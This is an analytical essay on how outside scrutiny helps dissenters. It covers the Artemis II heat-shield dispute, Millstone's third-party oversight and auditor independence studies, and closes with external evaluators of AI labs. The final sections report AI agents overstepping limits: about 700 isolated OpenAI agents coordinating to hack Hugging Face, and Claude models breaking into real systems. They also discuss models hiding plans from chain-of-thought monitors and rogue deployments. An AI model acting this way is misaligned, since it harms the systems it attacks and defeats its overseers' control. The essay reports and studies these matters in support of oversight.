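The technical argument was more evenly balanced than Camarda suggests. He cites an NESC chart showing that 40 to 45% of the medium and large pieces came off during the first four minutes of heating, before the part of the descent that NASA blamed. This weakens NASA's explanation, but the other 55 to 60% came off later, so a different path could still have prevented much of the damage.

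Camarda's point about the shield itself is harder to answer. The Avcoat on Artemis II was less permeable than the Avcoat on Artemis I, so it was more likely to trap gas. NASA had already installed the shield, and he believes the programme kept it to avoid a delay.

Camarda also objected to the Crack Indicator Tool, a model that engineers used to estimate when cracks would start. They had calibrated it on flat samples 4 to 6 inches across, whereas Orion's shield is curved and 16.5 feet wide. The tool does not predict how a crack grows or when a piece will break away. Camarda compares it to Crater, the formula that engineers used far outside the range of its test data during Columbia's last flight. The comparison between the two models is fair, but the Artemis engineers also had a full-size shield that had returned from the Moon damaged, with the capsule intact.

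Near the end, engineers cited a torch test on the composite structure beneath the heat shield as evidence that Orion would have some protection even if Avcoat came off. Camarda called this a "Hail Mary."

Olivas found the evidence persuasive, but Camarda did not. Whether it was good enough depended on what it had to prove. Artemis I's return, the new path and the torch test gave some reassurance that the crew would survive if the shield shed material again, so Olivas's conclusion was reasonable if that was the question. Camarda wanted a model that could predict spallation, and argued that without one nobody could honestly call NASA's estimates conservative. He had asked a retired NASA researcher with a more complete model to attend, but the researcher admitted that this model could not predict spallation either, so nothing NASA could have presented that day would have met Camarda's standard.

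Camarda also describes a review team member who said early on that he would not fly on Artemis II and later changed his mind. Camarda attributes this to a flood of one-sided information. He may be right, but a good review should also change some people's minds, and this member's change of mind alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Camarda had less to lose by speaking than people still working at NASA. He writes that employees and contractors were afraid to contradict the programme publicly, and that the head of the NESC's heat-shield team worried about who was leaking information. Dan Rasky, another heat-shield expert, spoke on television only after retiring at the end of 2025. NASA's ban on retribution covers formal dissent within the agency, so it offers little protection to someone who has lost an internal argument and wants to warn the public.

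### After the landing

Artemis II flew in April 2026 and brought its crew home safely. The shield had done its job, but one safe landing says little about how large the risk was. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a critic puts the chance of a fatal failure at 1 in 10 and NASA puts it at 1 in 1,000. An observer who thinks the two estimates equally likely to be right should, after a safe return, give the critic's a probability of

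0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

The observer's confidence that the critic is right has fallen only from 50% to 47%, because even the critic expected the crew to survive. A fatal failure would have raised it to 99%.

NASA had brought shuttles home safely many times before it lost Challenger and Columbia. Camarda's own shuttle flight also landed safely, but a large piece of foam came off the fuel tank during launch and narrowly missed the wing. Before the flight, NASA had put the chance of losing the crew to that piece of foam at 1 in 10,000, an estimate few people would have trusted afterwards.

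The condition of the recovered shield is more informative than the landing. A large drop in spallation compared with Artemis I, despite the less permeable Avcoat, would support NASA's decision to change the path. Similar damage would support Camarda's view that the new path would do little, and would mean that the crew had relied on the shield's remaining margin. Neither result could show whether the reviewers had heard the strongest objections and had the means to test them, since they could have reached the right answer anyway. Even if Camarda was wrong about the danger, he could have been right that NASA should have let him speak before it decided.

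## What evidence is there beyond the famous failures?

Artemis II is unusual because a well-documented warning was followed by a safe landing. Most of the cases people study, from WorldCom to Columbia, became famous because the dissenter was right and something went badly wrong. That selection leaves out mistaken warnings and correct ones that managers quietly acted on, so famous failures are a poor guide to what usually happens when someone objects.

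### Warnings that nobody remembers

Suppose an industry runs 10,000 projects and 10 end in disaster. Someone had warned about 9 of those 10, so anyone studying the disasters would find that 90% of them came after a warning. But suppose people also warned about a tenth of the 9,990 projects that ended well, or 999 of them. The chance that a project with a warning ends in disaster is then

9 / (9 + 999) ≈ 0.9%

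More than 99% of the warnings came before no disaster at all, which nobody could learn from studying the disasters.

The warnings in this example are still useful. Only 1 of the 8,992 projects without a warning ended in disaster, so disaster is about 80 times as likely after a warning. If a disaster costs $2 billion, a 0.9% chance of one is an expected loss of about $18 million, enough to justify a $10 million delay. A manager who has seen 50 warnings without a disaster following may find this hard to believe.

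Some of the 999 warnings may also have been correct. If managers prevented 40 further disasters by acting on them, then 49 of the 1,008 warnings were correct, or about 5%. Outsiders would struggle to tell those 40 from false alarms, because in both cases someone objected and no disaster followed. Famous failures therefore make dissenters seem more reliable, and managers worse at listening, than they are.

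Most of these disputes never become public. *Whistleblowing the inside story*, from the British whistleblowing charity Public Concern at Work, says the charity's advisers find that the vast majority of people only ever raise their concern internally. ECI's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) reports that at companies with the most effective ethics programmes, employees reported or dealt with 97% of the misconduct they saw. ECI is a compliance association with an interest in such programmes, and its survey could count only misconduct that employees noticed and were willing to disclose.

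The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut provides better figures, because both the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, counted employees' concerns and how many of them investigators confirmed. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, gives these numbers:

| Year | Concerns raised with the company | Confirmed | Allegations made to the NRC | Confirmed, among closed cases |
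|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 55% | 71 | 28% |
| 1997 | 199 | 55% | 74 | 20% |

Even at Millstone, a plant with serious problems, the NRC confirmed only about a quarter of the allegations it had finished examining. Some of the others may still have been true, because investigators cannot always prove a true complaint, especially one about a manager's motives. But a regulator that assumed every dissenter was right would have been wrong fairly often, and not every confirmed concern would have led to an accident.

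Managers have to make the same judgement with less time. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a problem of separating signals from noise, in which managers who act on more complaints miss fewer real dangers but chase more false alarms. The paper suggests that where managers and staff distrust each other, it is probably wise to err towards investigating too much.

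### How Millstone lost its employees' trust

Millstone had three reactors and, until the 1980s, a reputation for excellent engineering. Its owner, Northeast Utilities, then came under pressure to cut costs. Maintenance backlogs grew, and employees increasingly took their complaints to the NRC, which received an average of 42 allegations a year.

Since 1991, the company's own studies had repeatedly found that managers failed to fix known faults and tended to punish people who raised safety concerns, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). The NRC had also investigated, confirmed many of the complaints and cited the company for violations, with little effect.

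The balance changed after the company shut down all three reactors between November 1995 and March 1996, one for refuelling and the others because of equipment problems. In March 1996 Time put Millstone on its cover over the alleged harassment of employees who had raised safety concerns. Flach and colleagues write that the NRC acted partly because it knew the article was coming. In June the NRC placed the plant in a category that required the commissioners' permission to restart.

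On October 24, 1996, the NRC ordered Northeast to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. Northeast also had to hire an independent organisation to oversee the plan. The company could not restart any reactor until it had complied.

### What Little Harbor could see

Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants. The NRC interviewed each member of Little Harbor's team by telephone and required sworn statements that the firm and its staff were financially independent of Northeast. Team members were not allowed to have worked on the activities they would oversee. Little Harbor's contract also barred it from working for Northeast for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would have no reason to write flattering reports to win more business.

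The order gave Little Harbor unrestricted access to the site and let it observe the company's work, review technical questions and investigate alleged harassment. Its consultants read the files of the company's employee concerns programme and watched staff record new complaints. They reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften a finding before the regulator saw it. The company had to respond to every recommendation.

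Little Harbor was to encourage employees who brought it safety concerns to go to the company or, failing that, to the NRC, because it was not meant to become the plant's main complaints office. If an employee would do neither, Little Harbor had to pass the concern to the NRC itself. It had to protect the employee's identity from everyone except the NRC. An anxious employee might have disliked being sent back to management, but managers could no longer suppress the complaint without an outsider knowing.

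The consultants held structured interviews with 239 workers in June and July 1997 and with 298 in February 1998, choosing people from every department and work group. They asked whether people were willing to raise concerns, whether they expected the company to handle those concerns properly, and whether staff felt free to question decisions. Little Harbor combined the answers with its own observations to rate the plant on 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. The ratings ran from red (significant weakness) through three grades of yellow to green (world class). Red or the lowest yellow meant the plant was not ready to restart.

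Little Harbor criticised the company that was paying it. In July 1997 it reported that the employee concerns programme was not following its own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in it. By spring 1998 it had made about 111 recommendations, and Callan reports that Little Harbor considered 43 of the company's responses fully acceptable and was still evaluating 40.

### Two contractors get their jobs back

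In the summer of 1997, while Little Harbor was on site, the company dismissed two contractors from the group that handled motor-operated valves after they had raised safety concerns. Little Harbor did its own investigation. The company accepted that the dismissals were inappropriate and offered the contractors their jobs back.

Northeast then set up an Executive Review Board to examine proposed reprimands, suspensions, demotions and dismissals before they took effect. The board considered whether each one might be retaliation or might frighten other employees into silence. Its members were mostly senior managers, so it was not independent, but the head of an employee panel attended, and Little Harbor and the NRC could check its work.

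At Millstone, the NRC had made the treatment of employees a condition of restarting, so firing an employee in retaliation could delay a reactor's restart. The two Boeing engineers who won their dispute over computer networks had no such protection.

### Did employees become more willing to speak?

Employees took twice as many concerns to the company in 1997 as in 1996, while the number they took to the NRC hardly changed. In the first two months of 1998, the company received 47 concerns and the NRC 10. NRC staff reasonably took this as a sign that people were willing to approach the company. However, the company had also enlarged its concerns programme from three or four full-time staff to about 25 and was encouraging people to use it.

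Little Harbor reported that 88% of the programme users it contacted would use the programme again. NRC staff added in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) that surveys and interviews showed the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns.

These answers are harder to interpret than they look. Little Harbor first interviewed employees several months after the reforms began, so it could not measure how they had felt when conditions were worst. There was no similar plant without an overseer to use as a comparison. Employees also knew that the restart, and perhaps their jobs, depended partly on what they told the consultants.

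Surveys of this kind are ambiguous even when less depends on them. John Carroll, a professor at MIT's business school, helped survey engineers at another nuclear plant in 1996. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* reports that 85% of respondents agreed that too many people at the plant worried about being blamed for mistakes. Carroll points out that this could mean managers were too quick to blame, that staff worried too much, or that there were too many mistakes. His team therefore held group interviews to ask employees what their answers meant.

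Millstone began surveying employees about their managers before Little Harbor began its interviews. On a scale from 1 to 8, the average rating rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 that November. Nearly all the improvement came before Little Harbor had finished its first interviews. The survey measured leadership in general rather than willingness to object, but it suggests that something other than the consultants' advice was already changing the plant.

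### What restart depended on

The company had to meet four criteria for handling employees' concerns before it could restart a reactor. Employees had to be willing to raise concerns, and managers had to resolve them effectively. The concerns programme had to handle cases that managers could not settle. Managers also had to find and fix parts of the organisation where people did not feel safe speaking up. Little Harbor judged the company's performance on all four acceptable in April 1998. The company also had to correct its engineering records, repair equipment and improve its quality checks.

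In June 1998 the commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart, and it did so in July, after more than two years out of service. Northeast had much more to lose from the shutdown than Boeing did from a $3.1 million fine. The threat was also unusually well targeted, because the plant would stay closed until employees were willing to speak up, even if its equipment was sound.

Bruce Kenyon, who ran Northeast's nuclear business, told the NRC commissioners in May 1998 that Little Harbor's criticism had been valuable in raising the company's standards. But he said he was quite comfortable without it and expected to need it for only a few more months. He described the new environment as fragile, according to the transcript.

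NRC staff still saw some fragility in January 1999 when they recommended ending the order. By then Little Harbor had said it would support that decision, and the company wanted to keep hiring Little Harbor for occasional reviews, which meant changing the clause that barred it from further work. The staff did not object, because Little Harbor had been suitably critical and local people trusted it. Allowing the change was sensible for Millstone but set a risky precedent, since future overseers might expect similar work if they got on well with the company.

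The commissioners agreed to end the order. One of them, Jeffrey Merrifield, based his vote partly on the company's promise of continued outside audits (NRC, 1999). Unit 2 restarted that May. The NRC inspected how Millstone handled concerns three more times between July 1999 and early 2000 (Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, 2000).

Some critics accused the NRC of a whitewash. Its inspector general had just reported on how NRC staff handled harassment complaints at Millstone, and the commission's chairman, Shirley Jackson, said the report raised potentially significant issues, according to the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999). This weakens the case for Millstone as a success, because much of the evidence comes from the NRC, whose own conduct was in question.

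The Union of Concerned Scientists, an outside critic of the NRC, concluded in *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) that the agency's interventions had restored a healthy safety culture at several nuclear plants. It also suggested that the NRC's own employees might work in conditions as bad as those the agency had corrected at the plants.

In 2020 the NRC received three allegations about Millstone, no more than the industry average, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). In 1997 it had received 74. The drop is weak evidence that the reforms lasted, because the plant had a different owner by 2020 and a low number can mean either few problems or few people willing to report them.

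### How much did the outsiders matter?

Carroll and a doctoral student, Sachi Hatakenaka, studied Millstone for several years. The publisher's summary of their *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* credits the NRC's order and the third-party oversight, but above all leaders at every level who were open to learning. It adds that mistrust and anger could still return in new situations.

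The early rise in managers' scores fits this conclusion. Kenyon had arrived in 1996, and after a two-week assessment he dismissed two vice presidents and demoted a third. He and his managers also made mistakes. When they disciplined the head of the department that checked the plant's work, many employees saw it as an attack on independent oversight. Flach and colleagues describe how managers learned from such reactions what their staff believed.

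But Kenyon was appointed partly in response to the NRC, so the new leaders' influence cannot be separated from the regulator's. The company had received similar advice from its own studies for five years without following it. Most likely, the shutdown made the company willing to change, the new managers made most of the changes, and Little Harbor caught some of their errors and gave the NRC a reason to trust the rest of their work. Little Harbor observed that the effort was taking an extraordinary level of resources, which few regulators could demand of a plant that was still running.

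### Who exposes corporate fraud

Larger studies can avoid relying on one plant, though they usually include less about what happened to the people inside. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and traced who first exposed each fraud.

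Employees accounted for 17% of the fraud detections counted, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed many frauds.

The study also found that 82% of the employees whose names became public were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. People who reported anonymously may have fared better, and the figure leaves out anyone who persuaded managers to correct the accounts before a lawsuit. The figure therefore reflects the risk of exposing a major fraud, which is probably much greater than the risk of raising an ordinary objection.

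Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" attributes much of the difference to a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers from companies that cheat it. The law is especially useful in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. The comparison suggests that an outside reward can persuade people to speak despite the danger to their careers, but it was not an experiment, and health care differs from other industries in other ways. It also does not show that the reward gives employees more influence inside the company.

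### Are more complaints a bad sign?

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined complaints that companies handled internally, which most research on whistleblowers misses. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they obtained well over a million reports from a firm that runs hotlines for American public companies. They compared how heavily employees used each company's system with the company's later lawsuits and government fines.

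Companies whose employees reported more had fewer serious lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. Stubben and Welch wrote about the research in Harvard Business Review in 2018, reporting that a company one standard deviation higher in its use of the reporting system had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. This supports the NRC staff's view that the rise in concerns at Millstone was not in itself a sign of failure.

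Hotlines and complaints were not assigned at random. A well-run company might both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits, even if the reports prevented nothing. All the companies also used the same hotline provider. The research compares employees' reports with lawsuits and fines against their employers. It does not show whether the people who complained kept their jobs, or whether the prospect of outside scrutiny made managers take them seriously.

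### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence about auditors' independence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). Certain factories in the state had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could easily lose the client.

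Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59%. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the difference.

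The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions, presumably because they had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of fraud and hotlines. But the reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than an engineer's judgement about an untested risk, such as Boisjoly's warning before the Challenger launch, because a technician can measure the same chimney again.

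The researchers studied auditors and factories, not the factories' environmental staff. An engineer who wanted a better filter would presumably have had a stronger argument once the auditor stopped reporting that the old one was good enough, but the experiment did not test this. Little Harbor also shows that an overseer can be critical even when the company chooses and pays it, at least when a regulator checks its work and controls the restart.

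### When a bank hires a chief risk officer

Giving internal staff a senior title can even have the opposite of the intended effect. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, examined 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. Many had appointed a chief risk officer, partly to satisfy regulators. The paper found that these appointments were followed by greater use of new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets or events. These derivatives later contributed to the financial crisis.

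They offer two explanations. Many risk officers believed their job was to help the bank earn as much as possible for the risk it took, and recommended derivatives as a way to do so. Traders and their managers may also have become less careful because someone else was now responsible for risk. Both could have happened without anyone overruling the risk officer.

A bank that planned to trade more derivatives might have appointed a risk officer for that reason, and the study's statistical controls may not have removed this effect completely. The study does bear directly on internal staff, since it tracks what banks did after appointing risk officers. But it measures the effect of creating the position, and an outside regulator was only part of the reason banks created it. It cannot show what happened when a particular risk officer objected to a trade, or whether a bank examiner's support would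 have helped.

### Do staff use inspectors to win arguments?

The most relevant research would follow disputes in which compliance staff told a manager that an inspector would object, and compare them with similar disputes in which staff could not say this. There is little direct evidence of this kind, and it comes mostly from interviews and individual cases. None of the four studies records such arguments.

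Christine Parker interviewed compliance professionals and regulators for *The Open Corporation* (2002). In her account, companies often start giving compliance staff authority and resources after a regulator acts against them, or because they fear it will. The people she interviewed knew their companies well, but the compliance professionals among them may remember the arguments they won better than the ones they lost.

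Penalties can also affect companies that were not penalized. Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American companies for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), and 63% said they had taken some action on compliance after learning of a penalty against another firm. This figure relies on companies' own accounts, and the survey did not establish who inside them had argued for the change. Some managers may have acted without needing to be persuaded.

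In the spring of 1996, the vice president for nuclear operations at the other nuclear plant Carroll studied noticed that some engineers had gone quiet in meetings, and heard privately that a couple of managers intimidated people. Because harassment had helped to close Millstone, he ordered the survey that Carroll worked on. Half of the engineers who responded agreed that senior managers made workers uncomfortable about raising concerns. Management then took steps to improve communication and support its supervisors. The NRC's actions at Millstone had given the vice president a reason to ask why his engineers had gone quiet, without any of them having to call an inspector.

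## What outside scrutiny can AI labs' safety staff draw on now?

No American agency has to approve AI models the way the NRC had to approve Millstone's restart, so most outsiders who examine AI labs do so by invitation. These labs are the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google and Meta. Their safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, a tendency to act against the developers' intentions. A safety employee might object that a model is too dangerous to release, or that a public claim about its safety goes beyond the evidence.

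An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has an unusually full public record of this work, partly because it usually publishes the terms on which a lab gave it access.

### On whose terms

The most familiar form of outside scrutiny is a test before release. The lab chooses the evaluator, gives it access to the model and may answer written questions about the model's training. METR lists 2026 tests of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, some earlier agreements required METR to submit its evaluation reports for the lab's approval.

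According to the system card Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models in May 2025, the evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. Apollo could not have enforced its advice, but anyone at Anthropic who shared its concern could cite it.

In a second arrangement, the lab writes a report arguing that the risk from its models is low, and the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports that conclusion. Evaluators have also begun to assess whole companies, including models that only employees use, and to investigate incidents.

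The table gives the terms of four of METR's engagements. In each, the lab picked METR or agreed to take part, and METR could publish criticism but could not stop training or delay a release.

| Engagement | What METR saw | Contact with staff | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal critique, answers to questions | Private interviews allowed | Anthropic reviewed the text first |
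| Assessment of four companies, early 2026 | Each company's best internal models and non-public information | Company staff helped to design the process | METR, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of Anthropic's report | Not part of the review | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | METR staff worked in Anthropic's offices | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |

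### An internal critique and a corrected answer

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. On August 20 it gave a draft to a small group at METR, followed soon afterwards by a draft critique of the report from its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the report with both reviews as *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, therefore had an outside reader before Anthropic settled the final text.

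METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked what Anthropic told it. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, several of which concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down, which would make the monitors less useful.

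Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the chain of thought. METR's request for details prompted Anthropic to look into the question again. It found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it corrected parts of the report. The first answer seems to have come from a miscommunication inside the company about how it had trained the models.

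METR also tried to give employees a chance to contradict their employer. It asked Anthropic to share the checklist internally so that staff could read the company's answers. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately.

METR had managed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it. One interview is a very weak check on a company of that size. It is also risky for the interviewee, because colleagues could easily identify the source of any awkward finding.

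METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of breaches relating to sabotage. The absence of such reports, like the low number of allegations from Millstone in 2020, is weak evidence that nobody had a concern, and METR had only Anthropic's statement that there were none.

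The review improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident that its tests would catch a model hiding its motives. METR could not directly verify some of the figures Anthropic supplied, such as estimates of the computing power that had gone into each model. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication but made no changes.

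### Reports that went back for correction

METR's reviews in 2026 were more critical. Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated February 11 and a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed both and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second. It had found weak reasoning in several places and some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

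That reassurance came from the uneventful weeks after Opus 4.6 was released. An employee who had argued for holding the model back could not have used METR's review to delay it, because METR finished after the release. By then, those weeks had weakened the employee's argument.

METR also reviewed part of a broader risk report from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model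 automating an important field of research.

Anthropic again agreed to corrections, and METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. This is good evidence that outside review can improve a lab's published claims. Outside review has mixed value for an internal critic. A researcher who had complained about the survey in February would have had METR's support in May, but managers could have replied, accurately, that METR also thought the risk was very low.

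### Four companies at once

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. It published a joint report in May, after agreeing with each company which non-public facts the report could include.

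METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which a group of AI agents runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the joint report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But a company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR flagged this only when it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions.

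METR acknowledged that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

These compromises were reasonable for a pilot that might not have happened without them, but they make the report less useful to someone arguing from inside a lab. "Our competitor already does this" is a persuasive argument to a manager, and a report that avoids comparisons can't be quoted to support it. An employee who complained about a lesser problem might also find that METR had noticed it and left it out.

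Separately from the risk assessment, a staff member at Anthropic started a collaboration in which someone from METR spent three weeks testing part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and METR published an account in March. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A test like this could greatly help a safety engineer who suspects that a monitoring system is weaker than managers believe. METR's summary does not describe any disagreement at Anthropic before the tester arrived, so the staff member there may have had managers' support.

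### METR moves into Anthropic's offices

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Their job would include reporting incidents and checking whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with other organisations.

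Anthropic gave METR's six-member team company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reported that the team could publish its conclusions freely, except for sensitive information. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence include that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates.

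Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to do under the older terms. The review examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

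Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut parts of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made minor changes to wording and method but changed none of their conclusions. They had seen examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the monitoring team who held the same view could not have published those examples, but can now cite METR's judgement of them.

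The new access produced its first results on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. An employee who had made that argument in July would have waited sixteen weeks for outside support.

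On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study reports that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers advance faster. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and METR listed the important items it could and could not discuss.

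METR saw only a report for its October review, which was published without redactions. It saw far more for its November study, but a great deal of that study was redacted. Some trade-off between access and openness is probably unavoidable, because a company that shows outsiders its most valuable secrets won't want them published. METR's conclusions are still useful to an insider who has seen the same evidence, but an outsider has to take them largely on trust, especially since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

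#### Critics of the arrangement

In September, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. The post quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

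The point about staffing may become less important, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Social ties are a weakness, though the October review suggests that they have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank cannot make them leave.

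Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thought that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was getting ahead of the science (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026), because labs do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could prove true or false. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. These gaps affect employees as well as auditors. WorldCom's internal auditors could point to entries that broke accounting rules, whereas a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous often has only their own judgement to set against a manager's.

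### Investigating what went wrong

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and coordinated the attack over several days. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The Columbia board, by comparison, worked for nearly seven months and had its own staff.

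On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models had thought and done.

The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August only because it was assembling material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, and found no other incidents of similar severity. Preparing for METR's visit had led Anthropic to find the January incident before METR examined anything.

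Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR will see transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents happened, and Anthropic will allow its employees to talk to METR and share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

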